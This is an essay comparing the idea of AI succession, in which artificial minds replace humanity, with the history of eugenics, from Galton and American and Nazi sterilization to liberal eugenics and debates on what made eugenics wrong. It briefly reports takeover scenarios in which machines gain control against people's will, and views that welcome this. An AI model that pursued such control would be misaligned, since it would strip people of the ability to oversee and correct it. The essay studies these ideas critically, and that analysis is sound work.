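# How far replacing humanity with AI resembles eugenics

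## Eugenics and the idea of succession by AI

Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population by influencing who has children and what children are born. In the first half of the twentieth century, it was regarded as a science, and many governments backed it and sterilized hundreds of thousands of people in its name. AI succession is a hypothetical future in which artificial minds replace humanity as the main or only inheritors of the world. Successionism is the view, held by a few philosophers, engineers and technologists, that this would be good, or at least acceptable, even if humanity ended. Some critics call successionism a new eugenics because its supporters also want better beings to replace worse ones.

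### Eugenics up to 1945

Francis Galton, an English scientist and cousin of Charles Darwin, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, in a footnote to his *Inquiries into Human Faculty and Its Development*. He took it from a Greek term meaning "good in stock" and preferred it to "viriculture", which he had tried earlier. He needed a short name for "the science of improving stock", which was to cover not only the careful matching of couples but every influence, however remote, that helps "the more suitable races or strains of blood" to win out more quickly against the rest. Galton thus had whole groups in mind from the start. In the book's introduction, reprinted in part in Pearson's *Life of Francis Galton*, he proposed to learn from history "the practicability of supplanting inefficient human stock by better strains". He also asked whether doing so might be a duty, since people could then advance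 evolution faster and with less distress than if they didn't intervene.

Later eugenicists pursued this aim in two ways. Positive eugenics encouraged people with desirable traits to have children, and negative eugenics discouraged or prevented births among people with undesirable ones. Positive eugenics included "Fitter Family" contests at American county fairs, where families competed for prizes much as farmers entered their livestock, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014). Negative eugenics mainly meant sterilization. Its targets included poor people, heavy drinkers, people with mental illness, and people whom officials labelled "feeble-minded", a loose term for low intelligence that often also covered poverty and sexual conduct. Many eugenicists assumed that poverty, vagrancy and prostitution were hereditary.

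The eugenics movement had no single politics or theory of heredity. *Looking into the shadow* (Cavaliere, 2018) draws on the work of historians to show that socialists, liberals and feminists took part in it alongside conservatives and racists. American feminists such as Margaret Sanger allied themselves with eugenicists to win scientific respectability for birth control. Many eugenicists in Latin America followed Lamarck, who had held that parents can pass on traits they acquire during life, so they focused on improving the environment. Elsewhere eugenicists promoted public health programmes, sex education and limits on immigration. Cavaliere argues that they shared a concern with the quality of the population and wanted to preserve features that benefit the collective and reduce the transmission of harmful ones.

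*Forced sterilization of women as discrimination* lists Japan, Canada, Australia, Norway, Finland, Switzerland and Iceland among the countries that passed laws for forced or coerced sterilization between the 1930s and the 1980s. Britain, where the eugenics movement began, passed no such law. According to *Our values and our historical understanding of psychiatrists*, a sterilization bill came before Parliament in 1931 and failed.

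Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilization law in the United States in 1907. Twenty years later the Supreme Court removed the main legal doubt about such laws. The case concerned a 1924 Virginia act that allowed the superintendents of certain state institutions to have inmates sterilized for hereditary insanity or "imbecility". One superintendent applied it to Carrie Buck, who was eighteen when a Virginia court tried her case. Her mother lived in the same institution, and Buck had a child born outside marriage. The act required notice, a hearing and a right of appeal. Buck's side did not dispute that officials had followed these steps, but argued that no state could justify compulsory sterilization at all, and that imposing it only on people inside institutions was unequal.

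Holmes (1927), in *Buck v. Bell*, rejected both objections on behalf of the Court. He reasoned that the state may call on its best citizens to give their lives for the public welfare, so it may also ask a lesser sacrifice of "those who already sap the strength of the State". He found the principle behind compulsory vaccination "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes", and added, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." Only Justice Pierce Butler dissented. Wilson (2017), in *Eugenics and Philosophy*, reports the historian Paul Lombardo's finding that Buck, her mother and her daughter were probably not feeble-minded, and that supporters of eugenics had constructed the case to win the ruling.

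Doctors sterilized over 60,000 people under laws passed by 32 American states, according to *Victims of eugenic sterilisation in Utah* (Tabery, Novak and colleagues, 2023). About a third of the operations took place in California. Utah, which had far fewer inhabitants, sterilized at least 830 people between 1925 and 1974. Where the records give an age, the most common age group was fifteen to nineteen, and one child was under ten.

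Germany went much further, and faster. Its 1933 *Law for the Prevention of Offspring with Hereditary Diseases* named eight conditions, including schizophrenia, hereditary epilepsy, blindness and deafness, and added chronic alcoholism. State physicians and the heads of hospitals and prisons could apply for a person's sterilization, and a eugenics court of one judge and two physicians then decided. If the court ordered sterilization, doctors had to carry it out "even against the will of the person to be sterilized", and the authorities could use direct force. The psychiatrist Ernst Rüdin, who collaborated on the law, defended it with his own research on the inheritance of what doctors now call schizophrenia. As *Ernst Rüdin's Unpublished 1922–1925 Study "Inheritance of Manic-Depressive Insanity"* recounts, he extended those results to other illnesses and presented them as far more certain than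 he had before, without citing any later studies. Estimates of the number sterilized by 1945 range from 350,000 to 400,000.

In 1939 the Nazi regime began killing disabled people. Two decades earlier Karl Binding, a lawyer, and Alfred Hoche, a psychiatrist, had proposed the destruction of "life unworthy of life", and the planners of the killings adopted the phrase. They used the euphemism "euthanasia" for their programme and code-named it T4, after the Berlin address of its office. It began with disabled children, at least 10,000 of whom died in special wards from overdoses or starvation, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Nazi "Euthanasia" Program*. For adults, the planners sent institutions questionnaires that emphasised each patient's capacity to work. Teams of three physicians used these forms to select patients, whom staff took to one of six gassing centres.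 T4's own count for January 1940 to August 1941 was 70,273 dead. Hitler then ordered a halt after public protest, but doctors and nurses soon resumed the killing by injection, overdose and hunger. Historians put the total for all phases at about 250,000.

Eugenics in the narrow sense affects only who is born, so it does not include killing patients. The Museum nonetheless counts the programme among the regime's "radical eugenic measures", and the programme's organizers saw patients as both a genetic and a financial burden on the nation. The distinction matters for any comparison because most eugenic programmes, including the American ones, sterilized people and did not set out to kill them.

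### After the war

After 1945, the word "eugenics" fell into disgrace faster than the practice did. Eugenics societies changed their names (the American one became the Society for the Study of Social Biology) and moderated their aims, but sterilization continued. By the 1950s, genetics no longer supported the claim that sterilization could rid a population of disability or crime. Tabery's team describes how Utah's legislators responded in 1961 by dropping the requirement of a hereditary defect and allowing the sterilization of people judged unlikely to perform "the functions of parenthood". The operations continued in Utah into the 1970s, and the researchers estimated that about 54 of the people sterilized there were still alive in 2023.

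Sweden's programme also ran into the 1970s, under a democratic welfare state. The Social Democrats had come to power in 1932, and a law allowing sterilization without consent took effect in 1935, as *Suitable Sweden* notes. A state inquiry later counted 63,000 sterilizations between 1935 and 1975. The inquiry's head, Carl-Gustaf Andrén, found that compulsion dominated the first twenty years and that most operations from the mid-1950s onwards were voluntary, according to Läkartidningen's *Regering och riksdag var anmärkningsvärt passiva* (2000). A text from Forum för levande historia, a Swedish public agency, puts the total at 62,888 and warns against treating every case as forced, as newspapers have often done. It adds that 93 per cent of those sterilized were women, and that the authorities often refused women of good reputation who asked for the operation, since the state wanted to control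 their childbearing too. Sweden began to pay compensation in 1999, and the Los Angeles Times' *Payments to Forcibly Sterilized Don't End Shame in Sweden* (1999) reported a first round of more than $22,000 each to about 200 people.

Meanwhile medicine gave parents new ways to influence which children they have. Prenatal tests can reveal a disorder in time for parents to end the pregnancy. With in vitro fertilization, doctors can examine several embryos and implant the one the parents prefer. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui edited the genes of human embryos to block a route by which HIV infects cells. Wilson notes that philosophers and historians have taken a renewed interest in eugenics since the 1990s, partly because of such techniques.

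This interest led to liberal eugenics, the view that parents may freely select or alter their children's traits, without state direction. Its defenders, including the philosopher Nicholas Agar, condemn the old programmes and say that what made them wrong is now absent. In their view, parents decide instead of the state, and they act for the good of their child or family. Parents may also follow their own idea of a good life, so their choices will vary, whereas the old eugenicists imposed one standard. Liberal eugenicists also point out that today's genetics is far better than the science of 1920. They keep the old aim of improving offspring, which they regard as worthy in itself.

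Those who would let parents choose their children's genetic traits disagree about how much freedom parents should have. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "genetic supermarket" in 1974, while others want rules that protect future children and keep citizens roughly equal. Some also argue that parents have a moral reason to select. Julian Savulescu's principle of Procreative Beneficence holds that parents should select, of the children they could have, the one expected to have the best life, though he does not ask the state to enforce this. Critics reply that private choice can preserve old prejudices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the trade in donated eggs and sperm, where clients shop for intelligence, athletic ability and looks.

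### The idea of succession

The thought that machines might inherit the earth is older than today's AI industry, and its supporters come to it by quite different routes.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made an influential case for succession by AI in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He predicted that intelligent machines would outgrow and displace the human race, but he saw them as humanity's offspring and thought humans should welcome their success. He also described how a person might join them by having a surgeon transfer the person's mind, piece by piece, from brain to computer.

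Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a system learns from reward), defended a similar view in a 2023 talk titled "AI Succession". He holds that power will pass from humans to machines in any case, and that people should prepare for this and take pride in it rather than try to keep more capable minds subservient.

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues from ethics rather than forecasting. His *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) proposes the Artificial Replacement Thesis: once artificial creatures can live much better lives than humans while using fewer resources, humanity should bring about its own extinction to make room for them. He calls this "the good and decent thing" to do and leaves open whether it is a duty.

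Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, believes the great moral aim of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across the whole range of mental work) is to create a "Worthy Successor". He defines this as an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life (quoted in Torres, 2025, *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*).

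Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022 around the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote under the name Beff Jezos. Its founders believe that the laws of physics drive the universe toward more intelligence and greater energy use, and they say they have no special loyalty to biological life as the carrier of intelligence. Many people who adopt the label want only faster technological progress and less regulation, so using the label is weak evidence that someone would accept the end of humanity.

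### Childlessness, uploading and takeover

"Replacing humanity" can describe very different events, and discussions of eugenics and AI often slide from one to another.

Shiller envisions people gradually ceasing to have biological children and having artificial "children" instead, either within one generation or over several, each much smaller than the last. He would not impose this on people against their wishes, bar anyone from having natural children, or ask anyone to die early. The thesis also requires that the last humans live in reasonable comfort, since the principle behind it requires sacrifices only when they are small compared with the gain. He suggests that they would have one another and their artificial progeny for company.

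Merger and uploading start from people who already exist. Merger would join human minds with machines. Uploading would copy the structure of a brain in enough detail to run the mind on a computer. Torres mentions that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain preserved for this purpose. If uploading worked, a person might outlive their body, and nobody would need to be replaced. Torres doubts that it could work, because an uploaded mind would be a program that anyone could duplicate. If one copy were in France and another in China, Torres argues, neither would be the original person, because a single person cannot be in both places. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, whom Torres cites, calls uploading an expensive form of suicide. The argument from duplication is not decisive. Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped the modern debate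 on personal identity, accepted that one person cannot be identical with two copies, but he denied that identity is what matters in survival. On his view, a person who continues as a copy may have lost nothing important. Whether uploading is self-improvement or death followed by replacement therefore depends on which theory of the self one accepts.

In a takeover, machines gain control whether or not people agree. It could be violent, or people could hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take any back. Most writers on AI risk treat takeover as a disaster to prevent. Shiller begins his paper with their worry that creatures smarter than humans would be hard to predict and control, and he finds "something selfish" in it. According to Torres, Google co-founder Larry Page holds that if people let digital minds be free, the outcome is "almost certain to be good". Whether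 a takeover resembles eugenics depends largely on intention. A takeover that developers tried to prevent would be an accident, and would resemble eugenics no more than an epidemic does. But if developers welcomed the takeover, or built their systems with it in mind, they would have chosen humanity's successors.

Torres also introduced the terms terminal extinction, in which our species dies out with or without successors, and final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves none. Shiller's childless last generation would bring about terminal but not final extinction, because the artificial creatures would live on. If machines destroyed humanity and then broke down themselves, the extinction would be final. The terms describe only the outcome, so terminal extinction could come about through murder or through a long series of private decisions not to have children.

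Torres draws the distinction because the phrase "human extinction" obscures it. Many people who hope for a posthuman future say they oppose human extinction, but they count any posthuman descendants as "human". By that definition, *Homo sapiens* could die out next year without human extinction occurring, as long as something suitable replaced it. Torres concludes that such people object only to final extinction, and that listeners who understand "human" in its ordinary sense will misunderstand them.

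In July 2025 Torres drew the comparison with eugenics directly, prompted by a newspaper interview in which the investor Peter Thiel hesitated for a long time before saying that the human race should survive. Torres writes that the eugenicists of the twentieth century wanted certain groups within the human species to dominate the others, whereas transhumanists like Thiel, who hope to transform human beings radically through technology, want a new species to take over. Thiel wants to keep a biological body. Torres uses "digital eugenics" for the variant that would do away with biology altogether, whether people upload themselves or build separate AIs to replace them. The essay applies this term to the views of Altman, Faggella and the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes them as "pro-extinctionism" and claims that such views are close to the mainstream in Silicon Valley. The evidence for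 that claim is thin, consisting of quotations from prominent people and an anecdotal report by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier about AI workers he has met. Yudkowsky is also quoted as accepting the sacrifice of humanity only if it were the sole way, and a reliable one, to bring about superintelligences that care for one another and enjoy their existence. Torres supports the word "eugenics" with little more than the contrast between dominant groups and a dominant new species, and whether the word fits depends on what made eugenics wrong.

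## What was wrong with eugenics, and what the comparison has to show

A critic who calls AI succession eugenics may be making any of three claims. The historical claim is that the idea of succession descends from the eugenics movement. The definitional claim is that succession meets the definition of eugenics. The moral claim is that succession would repeat whatever made eugenics wrong. People move easily from one claim to another because the word "eugenics" already implies condemnation, but evidence for one claim does little to support the others. For example, proving that the idea of succession descends from eugenics would not by itself give anyone a reason to reject it.

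### Descent from eugenics

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru make the historical claim in "The TESCREAL bundle", a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. The acronym covers seven movements or beliefs. Transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism look forward to radically altered people, superhuman machines or the settlement of space. Rationalism is a community, formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky, that studies how to reason well. Effective altruism tries to do the most good using evidence, and longtermism gives great moral weight to the distant future. Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion, summarises the paper in an August 2026 essay for The Immanent Frame. By her account, Gebru and Torres hold that this bundle underlies the effort to build AI and has its roots in eugenics. They point to people and institutions that connect the two, and they warn that utopian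 plans for AI could end in horrors like those of the twentieth century.

One connection is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. But the origin of a belief does not show whether it is true, or whether acting on it would be wrong. Galton worked out the statistical idea of correlation while studying heredity, and his fellow eugenicist Karl Pearson gave it the formula that researchers still use. That history does not discredit a drug trial that uses the formula. Shiller's thesis rests on premises about how well artificial creatures could live and about what people owe to those who might exist. The thesis fails if those premises are false, but a link to eugenics does not show that they are.

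Van Geuns objects that Gebru and Torres extrapolate too freely from the links they find. In her view, early eugenics was "not a perversion of science but its normal application", and it was so pervasive that a connection with it does not distinguish any particular group. Statistics, on which today's AI models depend, developed alongside it. Her objection is a reason not to condemn a field merely for its historical links to eugenics. It does not show that AI developers inherited nothing harmful, and the pervasiveness of eugenics could equally be a reason to examine many fields more closely.

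In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, Ozy Brennan disputes the grouping of these ideologies under one label. The essay is not about eugenics, but it matters to the claim that the ideologies descend from eugenics, because any fault transhumanism inherited can extend to effective altruism only if the two belong together. Brennan grants that many arguments in Silicon Valley share premises, among them that human minds are not unique and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. But people can share premises without sharing a creed, as American Republicans and Democrats do with voting and equal laws. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects a superhuman AI to wipe out humanity, while the investor Marc Andreessen holds that delay will lead to deaths. An effective altruist may worry about AI without supporting transhumanism.

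This means we can't infer that people want humanity replaced because they belong to one of the seven groups. But it doesn't address the transhumanist strand, which has the closest historical links to eugenics. And one of the shared premises Brennan lists, about humanity's descendants among the stars, is fairly close to the idea of succession.

Van Geuns herself connects eugenics to AI today through what she calls secular religion. In 1904 Galton wrote that eugenics should become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future", by which he meant that science should take over religion's authority in matters of state and of sex. She finds a similar transfer of authority in the manifestos of AI executives. Altman describes the work of earlier generations as scaffolding, and in her reading the intelligence that human societies once shared passes to systems that companies own. Her subject is the promise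 of an "intelligence age", which is quite different from human extinction, and unlike Torres she does not use "secular religion" as an insult. The likeness may still explain a tone that Galton and Sutton share. Both describe the replacement of the worse by the better as a process already under way that people should help along. Many other movements have described history this way, so the tone alone is not enough to show that someone shares the faults of eugenics.

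Critics can at least use the history of transhumanist ideas to decide which ones to examine. If transhumanists took their measure of human worth from eugenicists, that measure deserves scrutiny, but critics still have to show what is wrong with it.

### Fitting the definition

Cavaliere shows that writers on reproductive ethics define eugenics in two ways. Some want a neutral description that covers the movement's many forms, and she gives the example "the attempt to influence the genetic endowment of future generations". The philosopher Jonathan Glover defines it more broadly, as "any decisions, including parental decisions, about what sort of child will be born". Other writers include a moral judgement in the definition.

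The neutral definitions are too broad to help us judge AI succession. If eugenics meant influencing what future people are like, succession would qualify, provided that artificial minds count as people, but so would schooling, vaccination and the choice of a spouse. Glover's wording is narrower but still covers a great deal. Cavaliere (2019), in *The problem with reproductive freedom*, mentions the Zika epidemic that began in Latin America in 2015, during which prospective parents ran a higher risk of having a child with physical abnormalities or developmental disorders. A woman who waited for the epidemic to pass before having a child made a decision about what sort of child would be born. If that decision counts as eugenics, calling something eugenics no longer condemns it, and a successionist can accept the label.

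The word "genetic" in the definition excludes the creation of artificial minds. A program has no genes, so building one does not influence anybody's genetic endowment. Shiller's proposal would affect humanity's genetic endowment by ending it. That could be called an extreme case of influence, but it would be odd to say that it improved the stock.

Defining eugenics as the attempt to improve a population by influencing who has children and what children are born does no better, because it doesn't specify which population. If the population is humanity, succession doesn't improve it, since no humans would remain. If the population is all minds, including machines, the definition fits quite well, because fewer minds of one kind come into being and more of another. So a critic who uses this definition to call succession eugenics must count people and machines as one population, which successionists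 readily do but many of their critics would refuse to do.

Wilson (2019), in *Eugenics Undefended*, objects to wide definitions on historical grounds. He is responding to *Defending eugenics*, a 2018 article in which Jonathan Anomaly described eugenics as any attempt to harness reproduction "to produce people with traits that enable them to thrive". Wilson replies that most eugenics tried to get rid of people with unwanted traits, or to prevent their birth. Thirty-five jurisdictions in North America passed sterilization laws between 1900 and 1950, and their prominent targets included "feeblemindedness", epilepsy and criminality. Galton wrote in 1908 that the "first object" of eugenics was to check the birth rate of the "Unfit". Wilson therefore thinks a definition needs two features that Anomaly's lacks. Eugenics sorts human beings by good and bad traits and treats them accordingly, and it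 aims to improve a society or a "race", with any gain to individuals as a side benefit.

Succession clearly aims at a better population, and the humans who die out gain little or nothing from it. But Shiller's proposal separates humans from machines, so no group of humans continues having children while another stops. Wilson's definition doesn't settle whether this is the same kind of sorting as separating some humans from others.

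The value-laden definitions look more promising to a critic. Rosemarie Garland-Thomson, a disability scholar whom Cavaliere quotes, uses "eugenic logic" for the aim of ridding the world of disability, and so of disabled people. Lazarus (2026), writing in the magazine of an American medical honor society, uses "eugenic thinking" for any ideology or policy that assigns different value to human lives on the basis of heritable traits, disability, race or ethnicity. His definition covers policies unrelated to births, such as a rule that puts disabled patients last in line for a ventilator. It does not cover succession, since a successionist may value all human lives equally and still rank another kind of life above them. Adding "or species" to the list would cover succession, but only by assuming that it is wrong to rank lives by kind, which is the point in dispute.

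Cavaliere similarly objects that such definitions in general determine in advance which moral questions people will ask, and direct attention to whether a technology deserves the name rather than to what it does. She cites studies in moral psychology in which a change of wording alone shifted people's moral judgements. For this reason the bioethicist Stephen Wilkinson would drop the word "eugenics" from debates on reproductive technology. Cavaliere finds it odd to protect people's reason by keeping a word from them, and asks instead for accurate descriptions that draw on historians' work.

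Some philosophers accept the label "eugenics" but deny that it shows a practice to be wrong. John Harris argued in 1993 that gene therapy is morally sound even though it is eugenics in Galton's sense, since both seek "fine children". According to the summary on PhilPapers, he objects to the old doctrine's idea that the "genetically weak" should not reproduce. He would replace it with a rule that no one should have children whose genes would significantly harm them. Caplan, McGee and Magnus (1999), in *What is immoral about eugenics?*, note that debates on genetic engineering treat it as a "given" that no sensible person could favour eugenics, but argue that nobody has made a persuasive case against couples who freely make eugenic choices about their own children. A successionist could similarly reply that even a critic who proved that succession is eugenics by definition would still have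 to say what is wrong with it.

### Sharing the wrong

The comparison therefore depends on the moral claim. In debates about reproductive technology, according to Cavaliere, this claim starts from the premise that eugenics was wrong because it had certain features, which she labels x, y and z. People who hold what she calls the continuity view say that a new practice also has x, y and z, and is therefore wrong. Those who hold the discontinuity view say that it lacks them and so, other things being equal, is not wrong.

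Neither argument works until someone specifies what its letters stand for, and Cavaliere finds that many authors do this with little regard for the history. Savulescu and Guy Kahane refer to the "moral atrocities" of the last century and conclude that their principles bear little resemblance to eugenics. Their critic Rebecca Bennett calls the use of embryo testing to create the best possible child a "eugenic vision" without specifying what makes it eugenic.

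The two camps condemn much the same things in past eugenics but weigh them differently. The discontinuity camp thinks the worst features were coercion and putting the population before the individual, along with bad science and prejudice. The continuity camp thinks contempt for disabled people and minorities was worse than the coercion, and it regards the drive to perfect the population as wrong in itself, whatever the means. It also sees coercion where its opponents see choice, for instance in the pressure doctors and scientists put on patients to take a test. Because they disagree about the past, the two camps can reach opposite verdicts on the same clinic.

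Some people use the discontinuity view to guide their work. *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, tries to identify the ideas that drove eugenic abuses and to build a rival ideology with a defence against each of them, so that society can have the benefits of reproductive genetics without the abuses.

A practice can lack every fault of eugenics and still be wrong for another reason. No government sterilized people in order to end the human species, so showing that replacing humanity with AI differs from eugenics would not answer the objection to human extinction. A shared feature also proves nothing unless it was part of what made eugenics wrong. Hospitals, for example, keep careful family records as eugenicists did, but they do nothing wrong by keeping them.

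The most systematic attempt to identify what was wrong with eugenics is the "autopsy of eugenics" in *From Chance to Choice* (2000), by the philosophers Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler. They consider five candidates: that eugenics replaced people instead of treating them, that it disregarded the variety of human ideals, that it violated reproductive freedom, that the state directed it, and that it distributed burdens unjustly. According to Cavaliere, they settle on the last. Wikler had reached a similar view in *Can we learn from eugenics?* (1999). He rejected all four candidates he examined there and described the moral challenge that eugenics poses for today's genetics as one of social justice.

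Wikler set a demanding test by looking only for wrongs inherent in eugenic doctrines. Even if many eugenicists did something terrible, it was not inherent if another eugenicist could avoid it and still hold the doctrine. A wrong that fails this test may still have been harmful.

### Replacing people instead of treating them

Perhaps eugenics was wrong because it tried to improve humanity by replacing its members. It left living people as they were and tried to arrange for different people to be born, whereas medicine ordinarily makes a patient better. Wilson lends this idea some support by pointing out that preventing a person's existence does not improve that person's well-being, so eugenicists could not claim to be acting for the good of the people they kept from being born.

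But respectable medicine also practices replacement. Wikler and Palmer (1992), in *Neo-eugenics and disability rights in philosophical perspective*, observe that much of medical genetics reduces disease by preventing the conception or birth of people who would have had it, rather than by healing anyone. If replacement were wrong in itself, a couple who screened their embryos for Tay-Sachs, a disease that usually kills in early childhood, would share the guilt of the eugenicists. *From Chance to Choice* argues instead, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that parents who can implant an embryo either with or without the marker for such a disease ought to choose the one without it.

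It is also hard to name a victim, because a child who was never conceived exists only as an idea. Wikler and Palmer mock the notion that such a child is like a passenger with a confirmed reservation whom the airline unjustly refuses to board.

The embryo case is hard to answer, and it rules out replacement as the general wrong of eugenics. Replacement still matters more here than in any debate about embryos, because it is the core of Shiller's thesis. *Eugenomics* (Aultman, 2006) reports from the book that eugenicists shared the aim that the persons who come into existence should be capable of enjoying better lives and of contributing to the better lives of others. Shiller could accept that aim if "persons" included machines. But parents who choose between embryos still have a child, and the defence of their choice may not apply to a choice after which there are no more human children.

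### One ideal of a good human being

Eugenicists had firm views about what kind of person the world needed, and they often favored people like themselves. Wilson notes that many of them counted being white or having northern European ancestry among the traits that help people thrive. Wikler and Palmer call the fault hubris, because some eugenicists claimed the authority to say what sorts of human beings should populate the earth. On this view, eugenics was wrong because it tried to breed everyone toward a single ideal, even though people differ about what makes a life good.

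But a eugenicist could drop the narrow ideal, and some tried. The American geneticist Hermann Muller, who wanted a eugenics free of prejudice, complained in 1935 that the movement had become a "pseudoscientific façade" for racists, fascists and reactionaries, as Aultman records. Some traits also look useful in nearly any life. Parents of all faiths and politics would prefer that their child not have Huntington's disease, and that preference requires no theory of human perfection. The thesis is therefore an objection to many eugenicists but not to the doctrine itself, and Buchanan and his colleagues did not adopt it as their account of what was wrong with eugenics.

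However, the appeal to health settles fewer cases than it seems to. Wikler and Palmer mention a television announcer in Los Angeles whom many viewers criticized for deciding to have a child who would inherit her fused fingers or toes. They add that short stature began to count as a disease when synthetic growth hormone offered the prospect of extra height, and that a hostile society might classify shyness or homosexuality as diseases too if someone found genes for them. A duty to select makes the difficulty worse, because anyone who must produce the best children possible needs to know what "best" means. Sparrow (2011), in *A Not-So-New Eugenics*, calls it a strong claim that people must use technology to do this. Successionists also need to know what "best" means, and they are ranking the lives of beings that do not exist yet.

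### Freedom and force

Most people who condemn eugenics would probably begin with forced sterilization. Cavaliere separates three complaints that critics make about coercion: governments interfered with people's freedom to have children, took control of the population's biology, and violated people's bodies. Virginia did all three when it sterilized Carrie Buck.

But eugenicists also promoted antenatal clinics, free school meals, and contests at county fairs where judges rated families like cattle. None of these forced anyone to have children or prevented anyone from having them, so a critic who thinks the contests were wrong needs a reason other than coercion.

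Many cases also fall between force and free choice. Aultman describes a scandal, reported by the BBC in 2002, in which Alberto Fujimori's government in Peru pressed 215,227 women and 16,547 men to be sterilized. It promised them "happiness and well-being" and economic rewards. Investigators found that only a tenth of those sterilized had agreed voluntarily, and even they expected to receive what the government had promised.

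Reproductive freedom also has limits, which most of its defenders accept. They rely on John Stuart Mill's principle that society may restrain people only to prevent harm to others. Cavaliere replies that births do affect others, through the size and make-up of the population. She quotes Brock's remark that many individual decisions, each rational and justified, may together be undesirable for a society. She ends by defending reproductive freedom as an imperfect tool that societies still need.

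Forced sterilization was a grave wrong, and it is enough to condemn the laws that allowed it. Eugenics does not inherently require force, since a eugenicist could stop at persuasion, but the doctrine may still bear some of the blame. Anyone who tries to change a whole population will eventually meet people who refuse, and the more the goal matters, the harder it becomes to leave them alone. This difficulty would be greatest for a plan that needs every human being to stop having children, because it could allow no exceptions.

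### The state and the population

Governments ran the eugenics programmes that people remember, and defenders of liberal eugenics treat the state's absence as a main difference between then and now. A government can impose one policy on millions and enforce it with police, whereas parents who choose badly affect mainly their own child. Governments also wanted lower welfare costs or a stronger nation, which parents do not usually hope for when they have a baby.

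This objection concerns both who decides and for whose sake. Eugenics has never needed a government to do the deciding. Galton hoped it would become a religious tenet that people would enforce on themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a private sperm bank called the Repository for Germinal Choice set out in 1978 to collect sperm from Nobel laureates, and although most were reluctant, the general idea caught on. Diane Paul writes in *Genetic Engineering and Eugenics* that hardly anyone now worries about states forcing parents to engineer their children. People worry instead that parents will choose to follow social norms of health, looks and intelligence, with the market serving them. Paul quotes the writer Bryan Appleyard, who calls this "the eugenics of the free market".

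*From Chance to Choice* denies that concern for the whole population is suspect in itself. In public health, for example, a government that vaccinates children wants a healthier population as well as healthier children, and few people object.

Cavaliere uses an example from Buchanan to explain why such a concern can be reasonable. In a group that meets to play cards, half want to play bridge and can, while the others can manage only Go Fish, a children's game. If the group chooses bridge, the weaker players cannot really take part, but if it chooses Go Fish, the bridge players give up the game they came for. A society makes a similar choice when it decides what its main institutions demand of people, and how many people lose out depends on the make-up of the population. In an economy that artificial minds had arranged for one another, every human might be unable to take part, like the weaker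 players in a game of bridge.

Buchanan and his co-authors reject the view that eugenics went wrong by looking beyond the individual. The state made eugenics far more dangerous because it could use surgeons, courts and institutions. But a company or people following a fashion could pursue the same ends, and the state's absence would not make those ends good.

### Who gained and who paid

*From Chance to Choice* argues that eugenics was wrong because of how eugenicists distributed its benefits and burdens. They claimed that humanity faced degeneration and that controlled breeding would produce fitter and more able people. The benefits would have gone mostly to those who already counted as fit, the rich and educated, many of whom were white. The burdens fell on an "underclass" that eugenicists defined by its unwanted genes, and whose members suffered segregation, stigma, sterilization and sometimes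 death.

Oklahoma's 1935 law provided for the sterilization of people with three felony convictions but exempted embezzlers, so a clerk who repeatedly stole from his employer was spared the operation that a man who repeatedly robbed shops faced. Jack Skinner, who had three convictions, challenged the law and won in the Supreme Court in 1942. Justice William Douglas wrote that the Court had no basis for inferring that the inheritance of criminal traits followed the law's distinctions between offences. Carrie Buck's case also involved considerations other than heredity. Wilson recounts that a member of the family that had taken her in raped her, and that committing her to an institution spared the family embarrassment.

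Cavaliere traces the injustice of eugenics to officials who first judged people's economic worth and then came to treat it as their moral worth. The belief that poverty and disability were biological made this easier, because it made people's circumstances seem inherited.

The justice thesis applies more widely than the complaint about force, because a campaign that only persuades can still be unjust if it addresses only the poor. Someone who accepts the thesis can also regard a population's health as a proper concern while rejecting what eugenicists did about it.

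The thesis does not explain everything, though. If a government chose people for sterilization by lottery, so that bankers and farmhands ran the same risk, it would spread the burden fairly, but most people would still be appalled. The violation of bodies and of freedom must therefore be a separate part of what was wrong. The thesis also depends on the bad science that other critics emphasise. The degeneration that eugenicists feared was not real, so they imposed burdens for a benefit that did not exist, and no way of sharing out such burdens could have been fair.

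Succession would separate those who lose from those who gain even more completely than eugenics did, since humans would make the sacrifices and artificial creatures would have the better lives. Shiller's condition that the last humans make only small sacrifices partly addresses this.

### The judgement that some lives are worth less

Many disability scholars and activists locate the wrong earlier, in the judgement that some lives have less value, which came before any law and could outlast its repeal. Others give that judgement and the use of force equal weight. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction*, an article on selecting embryos based on many genes at once, names two major evils of eugenic policies: the implication that people in poorer health have less valuable lives, and the imposition of those policies on the unwilling.

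The disability critique applies even to parents' free choices. Wilson (2020), in *Eugenics, Disability, and Bioethics*, discusses it under its usual name, the expressivist objection, which holds that selecting against a disability expresses a damaging judgement about people who live with it. Studies cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy found that 80 to 90 per cent of parents end a pregnancy after a prenatal test finds certain disorders. Parents may not intend to express any such judgement, but as Wikler and Palmer put it, "Some messages can be received even if they are not sent." An adult with one of these disorders may well conclude that most people would have preferred someone else.

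Critics also question how bad disabilities are. Mild short sight doesn't handicap drivers if road signs are large enough, so part of the disadvantage comes from how people have built the world. Wikler and Palmer add the case of a child with no musical gift in a family of musicians. The child lacks an ability the others prize but is as likely as they are to have a full life. In the radical version of the critique, even blindness could be one circumstance among many in a more just society. The claim is that people exaggerate what disease does to a life and then see little else in the person, not that disease is desirable.

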